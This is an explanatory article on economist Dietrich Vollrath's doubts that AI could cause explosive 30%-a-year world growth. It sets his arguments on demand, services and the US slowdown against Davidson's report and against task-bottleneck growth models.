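# Dietrich Vollrath's skepticism of AI-driven explosive economic growth

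## Vollrath and the claim he disputes

Dietrich Vollrath is a professor of economics at the University of Houston who studies economic growth. He argues that US economic growth slowed after 2000 mostly because of choices that people make once they are rich. He gives artificial intelligence almost no chance of making the world economy grow 30% a year, even if it becomes able to do every task that people now do. He disagrees with researchers who think such growth could well happen this century.

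Vollrath received his doctorate from Brown University in 2005 and became department chair at the University of Houston in fall 2019, according to his university page. He co-wrote the textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth*, according to the University of Chicago Press, which published his book on the US slowdown, *Fully Grown*, in 2020. He also writes a blog about growth, which he moved in June 2023 from growthecon.com to Substack, where it is called *Economic Growth Blog*.

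Vollrath disputes a claim about gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. GWP is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). Explosive growth means GWP grows by at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate.

### Growth accounting

Economists commonly write a country's yearly output, $Y$, as a product of three things:

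$$Y = A \, K^{\alpha} H^{1-\alpha}$$

$K$ is physical capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. $H$ is human capital, which here covers both the amount of labor (workers and their hours) and its quality (schooling and experience). $A$ is total factor productivity (TFP). Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that measured capital and labor do not account for. It therefore includes new technology, better ways of organizing work and anything else that affects output but wasn't measured.

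The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much capital matters relative to labor. For the United States it is about one third, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Growth Accounting* (2016). In terms of growth rates, the product becomes a weighted sum:

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha \, g_K + (1-\alpha) \, g_H$$

Whelan (2021) derives the same formula in *Advanced Macroeconomics Notes*, with plain labor in place of human capital. Suppose TFP grows 1% in a year, capital 3% and human capital 1.5%. Output then grows by 1 + (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 1.5) = 3%. If the population also grows 1%, output per person grows about 2%.

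If TFP and capital grow as before but so many people retire that human capital stops growing, output growth drops to 2%, even though technology advances just as fast. If people cut their hours so sharply that human capital fell by 3%, output would not grow at all, while productivity would still rise 1% a year. Much of Vollrath's case depends on this distinction between productivity growth and output growth.

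The formula splits growth into parts, but it doesn't explain why TFP rises or whether it could rise much faster. Explaining that requires a theory of where ideas come from, and the argument for explosive growth starts with such a theory.

### Two records of past growth

The fullest statement of that argument is Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a chance of about 80% that AI would be pushing GWP growth to 20–30% a year by 2100. Davidson examined whether economics gives strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% until 2100, which would mean her estimate was wrong. He concluded that it does not.

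He starts from two historical records that point in different directions. In the richest countries, GDP per person has grown about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. At that rate income doubles every 35 years, whereas at 30% a year output would double in a little over two and a half years. No large economy has come close to 30%. China averaged 9.5% over four decades of rapid catching up. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a shorter companion piece, illustrates the pace with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950. With growth ten times as fast, it would have taken seven years.

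The longer record looks different. In the estimates Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.3% a year around 1400, up from 0.03% around 5000 BCE, and passed 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. The curve that another colleague, David Roodman, fitted to this series reaches infinity in 2047.

Davidson argues from the long record only that growth has risen far outside its previous range before, so the lack of precedent for 30% growth doesn't settle whether it could happen. He doesn't ask readers to accept the curve itself. Models of this kind typically imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, which it isn't, and the ancient figures are so uncertain that growth may not have accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500.

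### The feedback loop

His main argument is about why growth sped up, and it depends on the fact that ideas can be reused. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same designs as the first. So a society that doubles its workers and machines can roughly double its output with the ideas it already has. If it also doubles its stock of ideas, output more than doubles.

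On this account, for most of history, more food led to more people, who had more ideas, which in turn produced more food. In Davidson's invented example, every hundred new ideas allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to find the first hundred. Once it has doubled, it might find the next hundred in 1,000 years and, after doubling again, another hundred in 300.

Economists call an input accumulable if people can increase its stock by investing output. Machines are the standard case, and before modern times labor was accumulable too. A stripped-down model shows why this matters so much. Let output depend on one accumulable input, $Y = X^r$, and let society spend a fixed fraction $s$ of output on making more of it. The input then grows at the rate

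$$g_X = s \, X^{r-1}$$

If $r$ is below 1, growth slows as $X$ gets larger. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is steady. If $r$ is above 1, which economists call increasing returns, growth accelerates. When people, machines and ideas can all be accumulated, $r$ is plausibly above 1.

The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. More output now raised incomes instead of population. Labor no longer grew in response to output, and machines and ideas alone did not have increasing returns. This fits the record since 1900, in which growth at the economic frontier has stopped accelerating.

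As evidence for this history, Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer's work on five regions that were cut off from one another for some ten thousand years, among them Tasmania, Australia and the Americas. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, as the theory implies. But five regions are a small sample, and Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Most papers on very long-run growth favor another explanation, a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. Davidson acknowledges this and thinks the feedback loop was an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

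### Growth since 1900, and what AI would change

To explain the steady growth of the past century, Davidson relies mainly on semi-endogenous growth models. In these models research produces ideas, ideas get harder to find, and lasting growth needs a growing research effort. The usual equation is

$$\dot{A} = \delta A^{\phi} L^{\lambda}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the yearly addition to technology, $L$ is the number of researchers, $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers add, and $\delta$ is a constant. The important parameter is $\phi$, which captures how the ideas a society already has affect the search for the next one. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology, $\delta L^{\lambda}/A^{1-\phi}$. For that to stay constant, top and bottom must grow equally fast, which means that

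$$g_A = \frac{\lambda \, n}{1-\phi}$$

where $n$ is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Davidson treats as cautious, put $\phi$ at about −2.1 when $\lambda$ is 1. On those numbers the research workforce has to grow 3.1% a year just to keep technology improving at 1%.

An expanding population can supply that for a while, but the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, and these models imply that income growth will then slow too. Davidson gives this explanation of modern growth a probability of about 75%, so he too leans toward a slowdown if there is no breakthrough in AI. He cites Vollrath's *Fully Grown* among his reasons. He and Vollrath disagree about what happens if the breakthrough comes.

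Davidson asks readers to imagine robots that can do anything a human worker can do, at lower cost. Total labor is then human labor plus robot labor, and robot labor can accumulate because a society can use its output to build more robots. This restarts the old feedback loop, with AI systems in place of people. More ideas raise output, more output allows more AI systems to be built, and those systems produce more ideas, so growth in research effort no longer depends on population growth.

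The same argument works if one thinks of AI as capital. Davidson imagines handing out a billion top-quality laptops to the workers who would benefit most, then another billion, and so on. By the tenth billion there is hardly anyone left to use them, which is why piling up machines has never been enough to sustain growth. That limit disappears if AI systems can operate the laptops.

But ideas would still be getting harder to find, and it isn't obvious that the revived loop is strong enough to overcome that. In one of the models that Davidson analyzes, growth accelerates if

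$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} > 1-\phi$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of capital in producing goods, as before, and $\beta$ is its weight in producing ideas. The right-hand side measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\phi$ rounded to −2, it equals 3. Davidson takes both capital weights to be about 0.4 today, so the left-hand side is 0.4/0.6, or roughly 0.67, and growth does not accelerate. If machines replace workers altogether, capital takes over labor's weight as well. Leaving 0.1 for land and other things that nobody can make more of, both weights become 0.9 and the left-hand side is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

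The model's tipping point, a capital weight of 0.75, comes from the particular form of the equations, and Davidson does not rely on it heavily. The gap between 0.67 and 9 is large enough that the conclusion holds under quite different assumptions about $\phi$. But the conclusion requires nearly complete automation. Davidson writes that AI would have to replace people "in most jobs, including cutting-edge scientific research," and also start businesses and run factories.

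This arithmetic concerns how much an economy could produce, while Vollrath's objections are about what people would want to buy and how much they would still want to work.

### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at "over 10%" in his conclusion and at about 30% in the outline of his appendices. He gets the smaller figure by multiplying two lower bounds and the larger one from his central estimates.

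| | Lower bounds, in the conclusion | Central estimates, in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently capable AI arrives in time | over 30% | about 45% |
| Explosive growth, if it does | over 1/3 | about 60% |
| Explosive growth by 2100 | over 10% | about 30% |

(The central estimates multiply to 27%. Davidson adds a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI, and rounds.)

The middle row is the relevant one for the dispute with Vollrath. The top row is a 2021 forecast about technology. Anyone who has since become confident that AI will be able to do all human work can ignore that forecast and use the middle row for the chance of explosive growth.

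Davidson reaches the 60% in two steps. He first puts 80% on AI workers having a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, mostly because he gives about that much weight to theories in which ideas drive growth. He then reduces that by a quarter for bottlenecks that the models leave out, such as regulation, the time it takes to extract and transport materials, and experiments that can't be hurried. He says he did very little research on these bottlenecks. He also warns that the total is unstable, and that on a different day he might have said anything from 15% to 60%.

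Vollrath puts the middle row at about zero, and his view is closer than Davidson's to the norm among growth economists. Davidson himself reports a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues in which growth experts forecast average growth in output per person up to 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1% a year, and none of them put the chance of an average above 6% at 10% or higher. However, the survey questions didn't mention AI or cover extreme outcomes, so the answers show what these economists expected by default and are little guide to what they would think if machines could do every job.

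Vollrath reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, answering a list of written questions and then debating the points with Davidson by email. He returned to the subject in a blog post on July 11, 2023, titled "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?" and subtitled "You don't even need to read this. The answer is No." The post responds to *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu. The review and the post are the main sources for his view of AI. They draw on the account of growth in *Fully Grown*, which deals with an economy that had already slowed down.

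## Why US growth slowed: the argument of Fully Grown

US GDP per person grew 2.25% a year on average from 1950 to 2000, and 1.00% a year from 2000 to 2016. If the earlier rate had continued, output per person in 2016 would have been about 22% higher. In *Fully Grown*, Vollrath tries to explain this drop of 1.25 percentage points.

The recession of 2008–09 explains little of the gap. Growth had already fallen to 1.21% a year between 2000 and 2008, according to the slides that Vollrath showed at a webinar on the book in January 2021. Open Letters Review's *Fully Grown by Dietrich Vollrath* quotes a further check from the book: even without the recession years, growth was at least one point lower than before. On the slides, he divides up the slowdown like this:

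| Cause | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Smaller families and aging | 0.80 |
| Shift of spending from goods to services | 0.20 |
| Less reallocation of workers and firms | 0.15 |
| Less geographic mobility | 0.10 |
| Taxes, regulation, trade, inequality | 0 |
| Total | 1.25 |

He labels the first two causes "Successes" and the next two "Failures(?)", with the question mark.

### Fewer workers per person

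The largest item comes from human capital. Vollrath's slides also split the growth of human capital per person into four parts (percentage points a year, with small rounding differences):

| | 1950–2000 | 2000–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers as a share of the population | 0.45 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| Schooling | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.39 |
| Experience | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 |
| Hours per week | −0.25 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
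| Human capital per person | 0.96 | −0.15 | −1.11 |

The 0.80 in his breakdown equals the change in the first row, so it reflects only the number of workers. Including schooling raises the total to 1.11, which the book gives as an upper figure.

The baby boom explains most of the first row. The large generation born after the Second World War reached working age from the 1960s on and had few children. The fertility rate fell from more than 3.5 children per woman in the late 1950s to about two in 1980, according to *The upside of slow growth* in strategy+business. Many more women also took paid jobs. With more workers and fewer children, output per person rose faster than output per worker. After 2000 the boomers began to retire, and the generations after them were too small to keep the working share of the population rising.

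In *Slow economic growth is a sign of success*, Vollrath (2020) argues that families became smaller because college education delayed marriage, women gained access to better-paid careers, and contraception let them take up those opportunities. Growth in schooling slowed because a country can't repeat the gain from getting most adults through high school.

Shorter working hours can't explain why growth slowed. In Vollrath's table, falling hours reduced growth in both periods, and by slightly less after 2000. Matt Clancy, who later took the skeptical side in the *Asterisk* debate, wrote two posts about the book. The second, *The slowdown we wanted*, nevertheless lists the fall in the working week from 39 hours in 1965 to 34 in 2017 among the causes of the slowdown.

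A rough check by the Harvard economist Edward Glaeser supports Vollrath's emphasis on workers. In the Manhattan Institute's *'Fully Grown' Review*, Glaeser finds that most of the slowdown disappears when he divides GDP by the number of workers instead of by the population. Output per worker grew 1.38% a year from 1970 to 2000 and 1.29% a year from 2000 to 2019.

The US population has continued to age since the book came out. Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026) reports that the share of the population aged 20 to 64 fell from 60% in 2016 to 58% in 2024. The number of older dependents per hundred working-age people has risen from 17.9 in 2005 to 27.2 now. Vollrath calculated that the working-age population would grow as fast as the total population if the country admitted an extra 255,000 working-age immigrants a year, an increase of about a third.

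### Why services resist productivity gains

The second item rests on an argument that the economist William Baumol made in the 1960s. Vollrath presents it in *Baumol's Cost Disease*, the eighth chapter of *Fully Grown*. Buyers of an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so its maker can cut those hours freely. But in many services, customers are paying for the worker's time. A half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor across the five players, and they can't reduce that by playing faster without spoiling the performance. The same is true of much of what doctors, teachers and waiters do.

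Vollrath allows some exceptions to this. A yoga teacher can admit more students and a professor can lecture online, but past some point the teacher can no longer correct everyone's posture and the professor can't comment on everyone's work.

If productivity rises faster in goods than in services, goods become cheaper relative to services. By 2016, US higher education cost almost 12 times as much as in 1980 and health care almost 5 times as much, while clothing and household durables cost about the same.

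That alone doesn't explain why people spend a growing share of their money on services. Vollrath gives two reasons. As people get richer, they want proportionally more services than goods. Goods and services may also be complements, meaning that spending shifts away from whichever becomes cheaper. His extreme example is a society that wants exactly one hour of yoga with each head of lettuce. Each takes an hour of work, so twenty hours of labor yield ten of each. If a head of lettuce then takes only half an hour, people move labor into yoga until they have 13.3 hours of yoga and 13.3 heads of lettuce. Lettuce productivity has doubled, but consumption of both has risen by only a third, and two thirds of the labor now goes to yoga, where productivity hasn't changed.

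Services went from about 40% of US consumer spending in 1950 to about 70% in 2017. Economy-wide productivity growth is roughly an average of growth in each sector, weighted by spending:

$$g_A = s_{\text{goods}} \, g_{\text{goods}} + s_{\text{services}} \, g_{\text{services}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that productivity grows 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. Moving a tenth of all spending from goods to services then lowers average productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points, even though neither sector has slowed. Vollrath estimates that the actual effect is about that size. The shift had been under way for decades, but he thinks it became large enough to matter for total growth only around 2000.

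He doesn't expect better policy to reverse it. If reforms gave every American the same health care for $5,000 less a year, people might spend some of the savings on cars, but much of it would go to travel, child care, education and more health care. Everyone would be better off, but services could still take as large a share of spending as before.

### Firms, jobs and moving house

The two smaller items concern how quickly workers and capital move to where they are most productive. New firms tend to replace less productive ones, and workers who change jobs or cities usually go where pay is higher. Americans now start firms, change jobs and move between cities less often than they used to.

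Clancy's first post, *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, considers why fewer firms are starting. There may be fewer good inventions to build a business on, which would be a technological slowdown after all. Large companies may have gained enough market power to keep newcomers out. Or slow population growth may be responsible. Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania argued in 2018 that when fewer new workers arrive, existing firms can absorb them, which leaves less room for new firms. In that case, the 0.15 points also come from smaller families.

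High housing costs may keep people out of productive cities, which would be a policy failure, but people may also want to stay where they are. Clancy cites work by Patrick Coate and Kyle Mangum on cities once full of newcomers. In Los Angeles, the share of US-born residents who were born in California rose from 20% in 1960 to 71% in 2010. Coate and Mangum attribute about two thirds of the national decline in moving to these deeper local ties.

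### What Vollrath means by success

Vollrath judges the slowdown by asking what Americans would have to give up to get 4% growth back. They could destroy half of all cars, couches and houses, which would shift spending back to goods. Or they could restrict contraception and women's careers, then wait twenty years for a new baby boom to start work. If nobody wants to do either, he argues, the slowdown came from things worth keeping, though he doesn't claim that slow growth is good in itself. He makes an exception for lower firm turnover and mobility, which he regards mostly as missed opportunities. He also thinks the United States may have a problem with how income is distributed.

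Vollrath considers the common explanations for the slowdown and finds that they explain almost none of it. Tax rates fell just as the slowdown began. Trade with China hurt some regions and helped others, with little effect overall. Markups, the ratio of price to cost, did rise, from 1.18 to 1.67. But he attributes the increase to a shift in spending toward firms whose markups were already high, many of them in health care, education and technology, and he thinks this shift kept growth from falling further.

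Part of the slowdown that Vollrath attributes to labor is harder to call a success. Edwards (2020), in *Is this the secret of successful slowing?*, notes that labor force participation among Americans aged 15 to 64 fell by more than four percentage points between 2000 and 2020. Without that fall, the workforce would have been 5% larger, which would have added about 0.25 points of growth a year over the twenty years, or nearly a third of Vollrath's 0.80. Retirement at 65 or later can't explain the fall. Edwards suspects that some of it reflects former factory workers who never got training for other jobs. Nintil's *Comments on 'Fully Grown'*, a mostly favorable blog post, anticipates another objection, that people may be having fewer children than they want.

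### How well the numbers hold up

Some of the weight on labor comes from a choice of formula. Vollrath's tables credit human capital with its full growth rate, whereas the standard growth formula gives it a weight of about two thirds. The full weight is what results from measuring capital relative to output:

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha} + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(g_K - g_Y) + g_H$$

An economy with fewer workers also builds fewer machines for them to use, so this version attributes both declines to labor. That is sensible over long periods. With the two-thirds weight, though, the fall in workers would directly account for about 0.53 points instead of 0.80, and the rest would be counted under capital.

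The breakdown also doesn't quite match the accounting behind it. The three smaller causes add up to 0.45 percentage points, but productivity growth in Vollrath's tables fell by only 0.25 points, from 1.51% to 1.26%. The two numbers differ mainly because the headline figure leaves out schooling. On either figure, a technological slowdown could explain less than half of the fall in GDP growth.

The fall in productivity growth could still be real. Clancy notes that TFP growth also fell within various sectors, which a shift of spending between sectors can't explain. Earlier changes in productivity growth came largely from within sectors too. VoxEU's *Industry Anatomy of the Transatlantic Productivity Growth Slowdown* finds that after 1972 US productivity growth in commodity-producing industries dropped from 3.39% to 1.45% a year, while services showed no net change. Vollrath's 1950–2000 average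 includes those weak years, which makes the later fall look smaller.

Inklaar and Ruzic (2023) conclude in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* that slower TFP growth was the immediate cause of the slowdown that began in the mid-2000s in the United States and large European countries. Their finding is compatible with Vollrath's, although the two seem to contradict each other. Inklaar and Ruzic are explaining labor productivity, which leaves out changes in the share of people who work, so their analysis excludes the largest item in Vollrath's account.

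Growth accounting also treats labor and productivity as separate, although productivity may respond to the supply of labor. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* summarizes research in which lower birth rates were associated with more patents for labor-saving technology, faster TFP growth and higher income per worker. The researchers found no significant effect on total GDP, even though the working-age population shrank. If firms automate when workers are scarce, 0.80 points overstates how much aging slowed growth on balance.

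Glaeser accepts Vollrath's explanation about labor but not the one about services. He argues that few services need a fixed amount of labor, and that productivity could grow strongly in health care, hospitality and construction. He suspects that regulation is holding these industries back. Vollrath answers that, across US states and industries, more regulation was if anything associated with faster growth. This is weak evidence, because the causation could run the other way. In Nintil's example from housing, building rules make a city so expensive that only highly productive workers can afford to live there, so strict rules and high productivity appear together even if the rules do harm.

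The argument also fits some countries better than others. On June 15, 2023, Vollrath extended it to Europe in three blog posts, which covered human capital and productivity separately. He subtitled the productivity post "More unintended consequences of things going right." *Demographic Obstacles to European Growth* also connects aging with the slowdown in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom since the early 1990s, partly through the taxes that pay for pensions. The argument fits Australia poorly. Edwards notes that labor force participation there reached a record high while growth slowed, and attributes the slowdown to weak investment and productivity.

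### Gordon's rival account

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, gave the best-known alternative explanation in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that recent inventions don't compare with the car or the telephone. In *Debt supercycle versus secular stagnation*, Rogoff (2024) writes that Gordon thinks inventions with a large economic effect are becoming scarcer after 250 years of progress and sees no end to the trend.

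Vollrath replies that productivity statistics are a poor measure of technology, since they fall when people merely change what they buy. Gordon is also describing the century and a half since the Civil War, while Vollrath is explaining a slowdown after 2000. So Gordon could be right that the great inventions came early and still be wrong about the last twenty years.

Vollrath also doubts that self-driving cars or 3D printing will raise growth as much as the car and the telephone did, but his reason is partly different. He thinks many such advances would make goods even cheaper and shift more spending into services.

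### What this means for forecasts

If Vollrath is right, slow GDP growth since 2000 is not evidence that technology has stalled. By the same reasoning, technology could improve quickly without GDP growing quickly, if the workforce shrinks or people spend their gains on things technology doesn't improve.

This breakdown doesn't rule out an acceleration. Its largest item is a shortage of workers, and AI that could do human jobs would supply the missing labor. In Davidson's model, such AI would also restart the feedback loop between output and ideas. The shift toward services, the part of the argument Vollrath later applied to AI, accounts for only 0.20 points of the 1.25-point slowdown. That shift would have to become much stronger to hold back an economy with abundant AI labor.

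## If AI improves some products faster than others

Vollrath thinks the shift in spending that slowed US growth slightly would become much stronger if AI made productivity grow very fast. He explains why in his review of Davidson's report. Davidson published the review together with their emails about it. Vollrath appears there only as "Reviewer", but Davidson links to it under Vollrath's name in an appendix listing the reviews.

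### How uneven progress slows growth

Vollrath assumes that AI will improve some products faster than others. If people regard the products as complements, spending moves toward those that improve more slowly, as it moved from goods to services. Manufacturers have become very good at making refrigerators, but people don't buy ten or twelve of them. They spend their money on vacations, surgery or classes instead.

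As the fast-improving product's share of total spending falls, it has less weight in economy-wide productivity growth, which slows toward the rate of the slowest-improving product. This happens sooner if the fast-improving product improves more quickly.

How quickly growth sinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the ratio in which people buy two products responds to their relative price. Below 1, the products are complements. For two products A and B that start with equal shares and equal prices,

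$$\frac{s_A}{s_B} = \left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

where $s$ is a product's expenditure share, $p$ its price and $\sigma$ the elasticity.

Vollrath mentions a case in which productivity grows 50% a year in A and 10% in B, but he doesn't work out how growth would change over time. As an illustration, let the elasticity be 0.5. Growth starts at 30%. After ten years, A's share has fallen from 50% to 17% and growth to about 17%. After twenty years, A's share is 4% and growth is about 12%. Other elasticities give quite different results:

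| Elasticity of substitution | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 17% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30% | 48% | 50% |

In this example, growth stays high despite the drag. With an elasticity of 0.5, output after twenty years is more than twenty times its starting level, and growth never drops below 10%, over three times the recent world rate.

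The outcome is much worse if B doesn't improve at all. Vollrath's example is 100% growth in A and none in B, where total growth eventually falls to zero. Output then has a ceiling. If a fraction $f$ of spending initially goes to products that never improve, and workers can move freely into making them, output can rise at most by a factor of

$$f^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With half of spending on B and an elasticity of 0.5, output levels off at four times its starting level, however cheap A becomes. But if only 1% of spending initially goes to products that never improve, output levels off at 10,000 times its starting level. If everything else improves by 50% a year, growth stays above 30% for about twenty years. The demand argument therefore can't rule out explosive growth without an estimate of how much people spend on things AI can't improve.

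Vollrath names three ways he could be wrong. First, AI might raise productivity quickly in every product, so that even the slowest rate would be high. Second, products might be substitutes, so that spending moves toward whatever gets cheaper, as in the last row of the table. He thinks the historical decline of manufacturing's share of output is evidence against this. Third, AI might invent new kinds of products, which would attract spending and keep growth up at least for a while.

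### Poor countries and the very rich

In the emails, Davidson replied that most of the world is nowhere near having all the refrigerators it wants. Average world income is about a sixth of the US average, so if everyone caught up, gross world product would rise sixfold. Vollrath called this a good counterargument but pointed out that with growth of 30% a year, everyone would soon be rich enough for the demand effects to begin. He conceded that this point might still be a hundred years away.

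At 30% a year, a sixfold rise takes about seven years. That would count as explosive growth, but Davidson's probability is for growth that lasts more than ten years, in which time output per person would rise about fourteenfold. Catching up with the United States therefore wouldn't be enough to meet his definition, and people in rich countries would also have to want much more.

Davidson argued that people would keep buying more as they got richer. Some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the US average, and raising everyone to those levels would multiply gross world product by 60 to 6,000. Vollrath replied that Jeff Bezos has roughly 60,000 times his wealth but certainly not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. He thinks Bezos invests most of his income and spends much of the rest on things that take a lot of work to make, such as a tailored suit of yarn hand-spun by Peruvian villagers.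 If everyone became that rich and bought such suits, spending would shift to products whose productivity hardly grows.

Vollrath adds that the investments are "not part of GDP", which is only partly right. GDP doesn't rise if Bezos buys existing shares, but if a company uses his money to build machines or a data center, that spending is part of GDP. This matters because investment drives Davidson's feedback loop. An economy in which the rich save nearly everything and their savings pay for new machines could grow very quickly even if nobody wanted another refrigerator.

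Vollrath also gave a numerical example, which supports Davidson more than it supports him. Ninety-nine people each consume one unit of goods, and each unit takes one unit of inputs. Bezos consumes 10,000 units that take two units of inputs each. Together they get 10,099 units of goods from 20,099 units of inputs, or slightly more than half a unit per unit of input. If all hundred consumed as Bezos does, they would get 1,000,000 units of goods from 2,000,000 units of inputs, so productivity would fall slightly, to exactly one half.

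But output would be 99 times as high, and explosive growth is defined by output. Vollrath acknowledges the increase and asks whether people would want to use up so many inputs. Davidson's scenario involves such an increase in inputs, with robots supplying the labor. Growth in the example is limited only if people have to make the extra goods themselves, as they do with a hand-spun suit.

Later in the exchange, Vollrath was less certain about how strong the drag would be. He was sure that productivity would reach a maximum, but he considered maximums of 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 times today's level and was open to the last two. At 30% a year, productivity would take about 18 years to rise a hundredfold and 26 years to rise a thousandfold, so either maximum would leave room for many years of explosive growth. Vollrath expects productivity to take decades or centuries to reach its maximum because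 growth would slow along the way, but nothing in the emails establishes that it would slow early enough to prevent explosive growth.

### Armies, butlers and medical research

Davidson offered military competition as another exception. If AI made weapons much cheaper to produce, countries trying to outdo one another might spend more on them. Vollrath agreed that demand would then support Davidson's argument.

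Vollrath conceded more when Davidson asked about robots that could mine raw materials and build more robots without human help. People might stop once they had enough robots to meet their immediate needs, or they might keep making them to do research, above all on human health. Vollrath accepted that health may be different from cars, refrigerators or butlers, because people will probably always want to be a little healthier. Demand for health could even accelerate, since a long life is worth more when living conditions are good. In that case, he wrote, he could see people producing robots without limit.

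This is a large exception. Building the robots and running the research would both count toward GDP, so one goal that people never tire of might be enough to keep output growing. However, most of the benefit might not show up in GDP. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that better health from AI research could matter more for well-being than AI's effect on economic growth.

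### Bottlenecks in production

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model on a related idea. In their model, the slow part of the economy consists of tasks that machines can't do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey revised in September 2025, present a simple version. Producing anything requires a whole range of tasks, and the tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. Machines can do a fraction $b$ of them, and people have to do the rest. If machines are plentiful, output is

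$$Y = L \, (1-b)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $L$ is labor and $\sigma$ is now the elasticity between tasks. This is the same ceiling as before, with the fraction of tasks that still need people in place of $f$. Each time automation halves that fraction, workers can put twice as much effort into each remaining task.

In the model, automation could be nearly complete without unusual growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks every year makes output grow 2% a year, and this can continue indefinitely. Growth of 30% a year would require automating about 12% of the remaining tasks every year.

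Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same kind of model to defend the case for explosive growth. Besiroglu also took that side in the *Asterisk* debate. If AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and people still have to do the other 10%, output rises a hundredfold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If that rise takes less than about 17 years, growth averages more than 30% a year, even though the remaining 10% of tasks are still a bottleneck.

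They also argue that the largest gains come last. If AI automates one percentage point of all tasks each year, and those tasks become practically free, the formula gives growth of 2% at the start, 4% when half the tasks are left, 23% when a tenth are left, and more than 30% when 8% are left. In Vollrath's example, growth is instead highest at the start, because he assumes that the slow products stay slow. Growth speeds up if AI keeps automating the tasks that were holding growth back.

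The hundredfold figure rests on several assumptions that raise it. It assumes that workers who lose their old tasks all move to the remaining ones. If none could, output would rise only tenfold. It also assumes that AI can supply practically unlimited work on the tasks it takes over, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. That limit may not last long. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over eight years.

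The elasticity is the weakest part of the calculation. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range, 0.45 to 0.87, from research on how easily US firms substitute capital for labor, which may be a poor guide to how easily one task can substitute for another. They also admit they have no good information on what fraction of tasks would resist automation.

### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) calls such bottlenecks weak links. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

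The Conversable Economist blog post reports two of his calculations. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would raise output only modestly. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, which Jones treats as half of all inputs, GDP would rise by 19%, or less than one percentage point a year if spread over twenty years.

The 19% figure is illustrative and depends heavily on how much the other half of the economy limits output. The bottleneck model gives the same number if the elasticity is 0.2 and workers don't move to other tasks, though Jones may have reached it another way. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double, or quadruple if workers could also move.

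Jones and Christopher Tonetti used a fuller model of weak links to simulate the future. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports their finding that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Coey thinks their treatment of bottlenecks largely explains why economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do.

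These results support Vollrath's doubts about rapid growth in the next few decades more than his claim that explosive growth wouldn't happen even if AI could do every human task. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A person who chooses which matrix to invert is a weak link only until AI can make that choice equally well.

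### What would still need people

Trammell and Korinek, like Davidson, find that growth accelerates if machines can do all the work of production and keep improving. Land and natural resources would slow growth somewhat, but they account for less than 5% of income today. In one version of the model where that share stays at 5%, full automation still raises long-run growth more than tenfold.

Their analysis also includes a condition that resembles Vollrath's point about refrigerators. Accelerating growth requires people to keep investing, and in the model they do, unless the value of additional consumption falls more and more steeply as they get richer. Whether it would fall that way depends on human desires, which growth models have to make assumptions about.

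The survey also considers an economy in which machines can build machines but consumer products still need human labor. If labor and machines are complements in making those products, consumption stays limited while the number of machines grows rapidly. GDP counts the machines too, so it could grow much faster than consumption. But it isn't clear why people would keep paying for machines that add so little to what they can consume.

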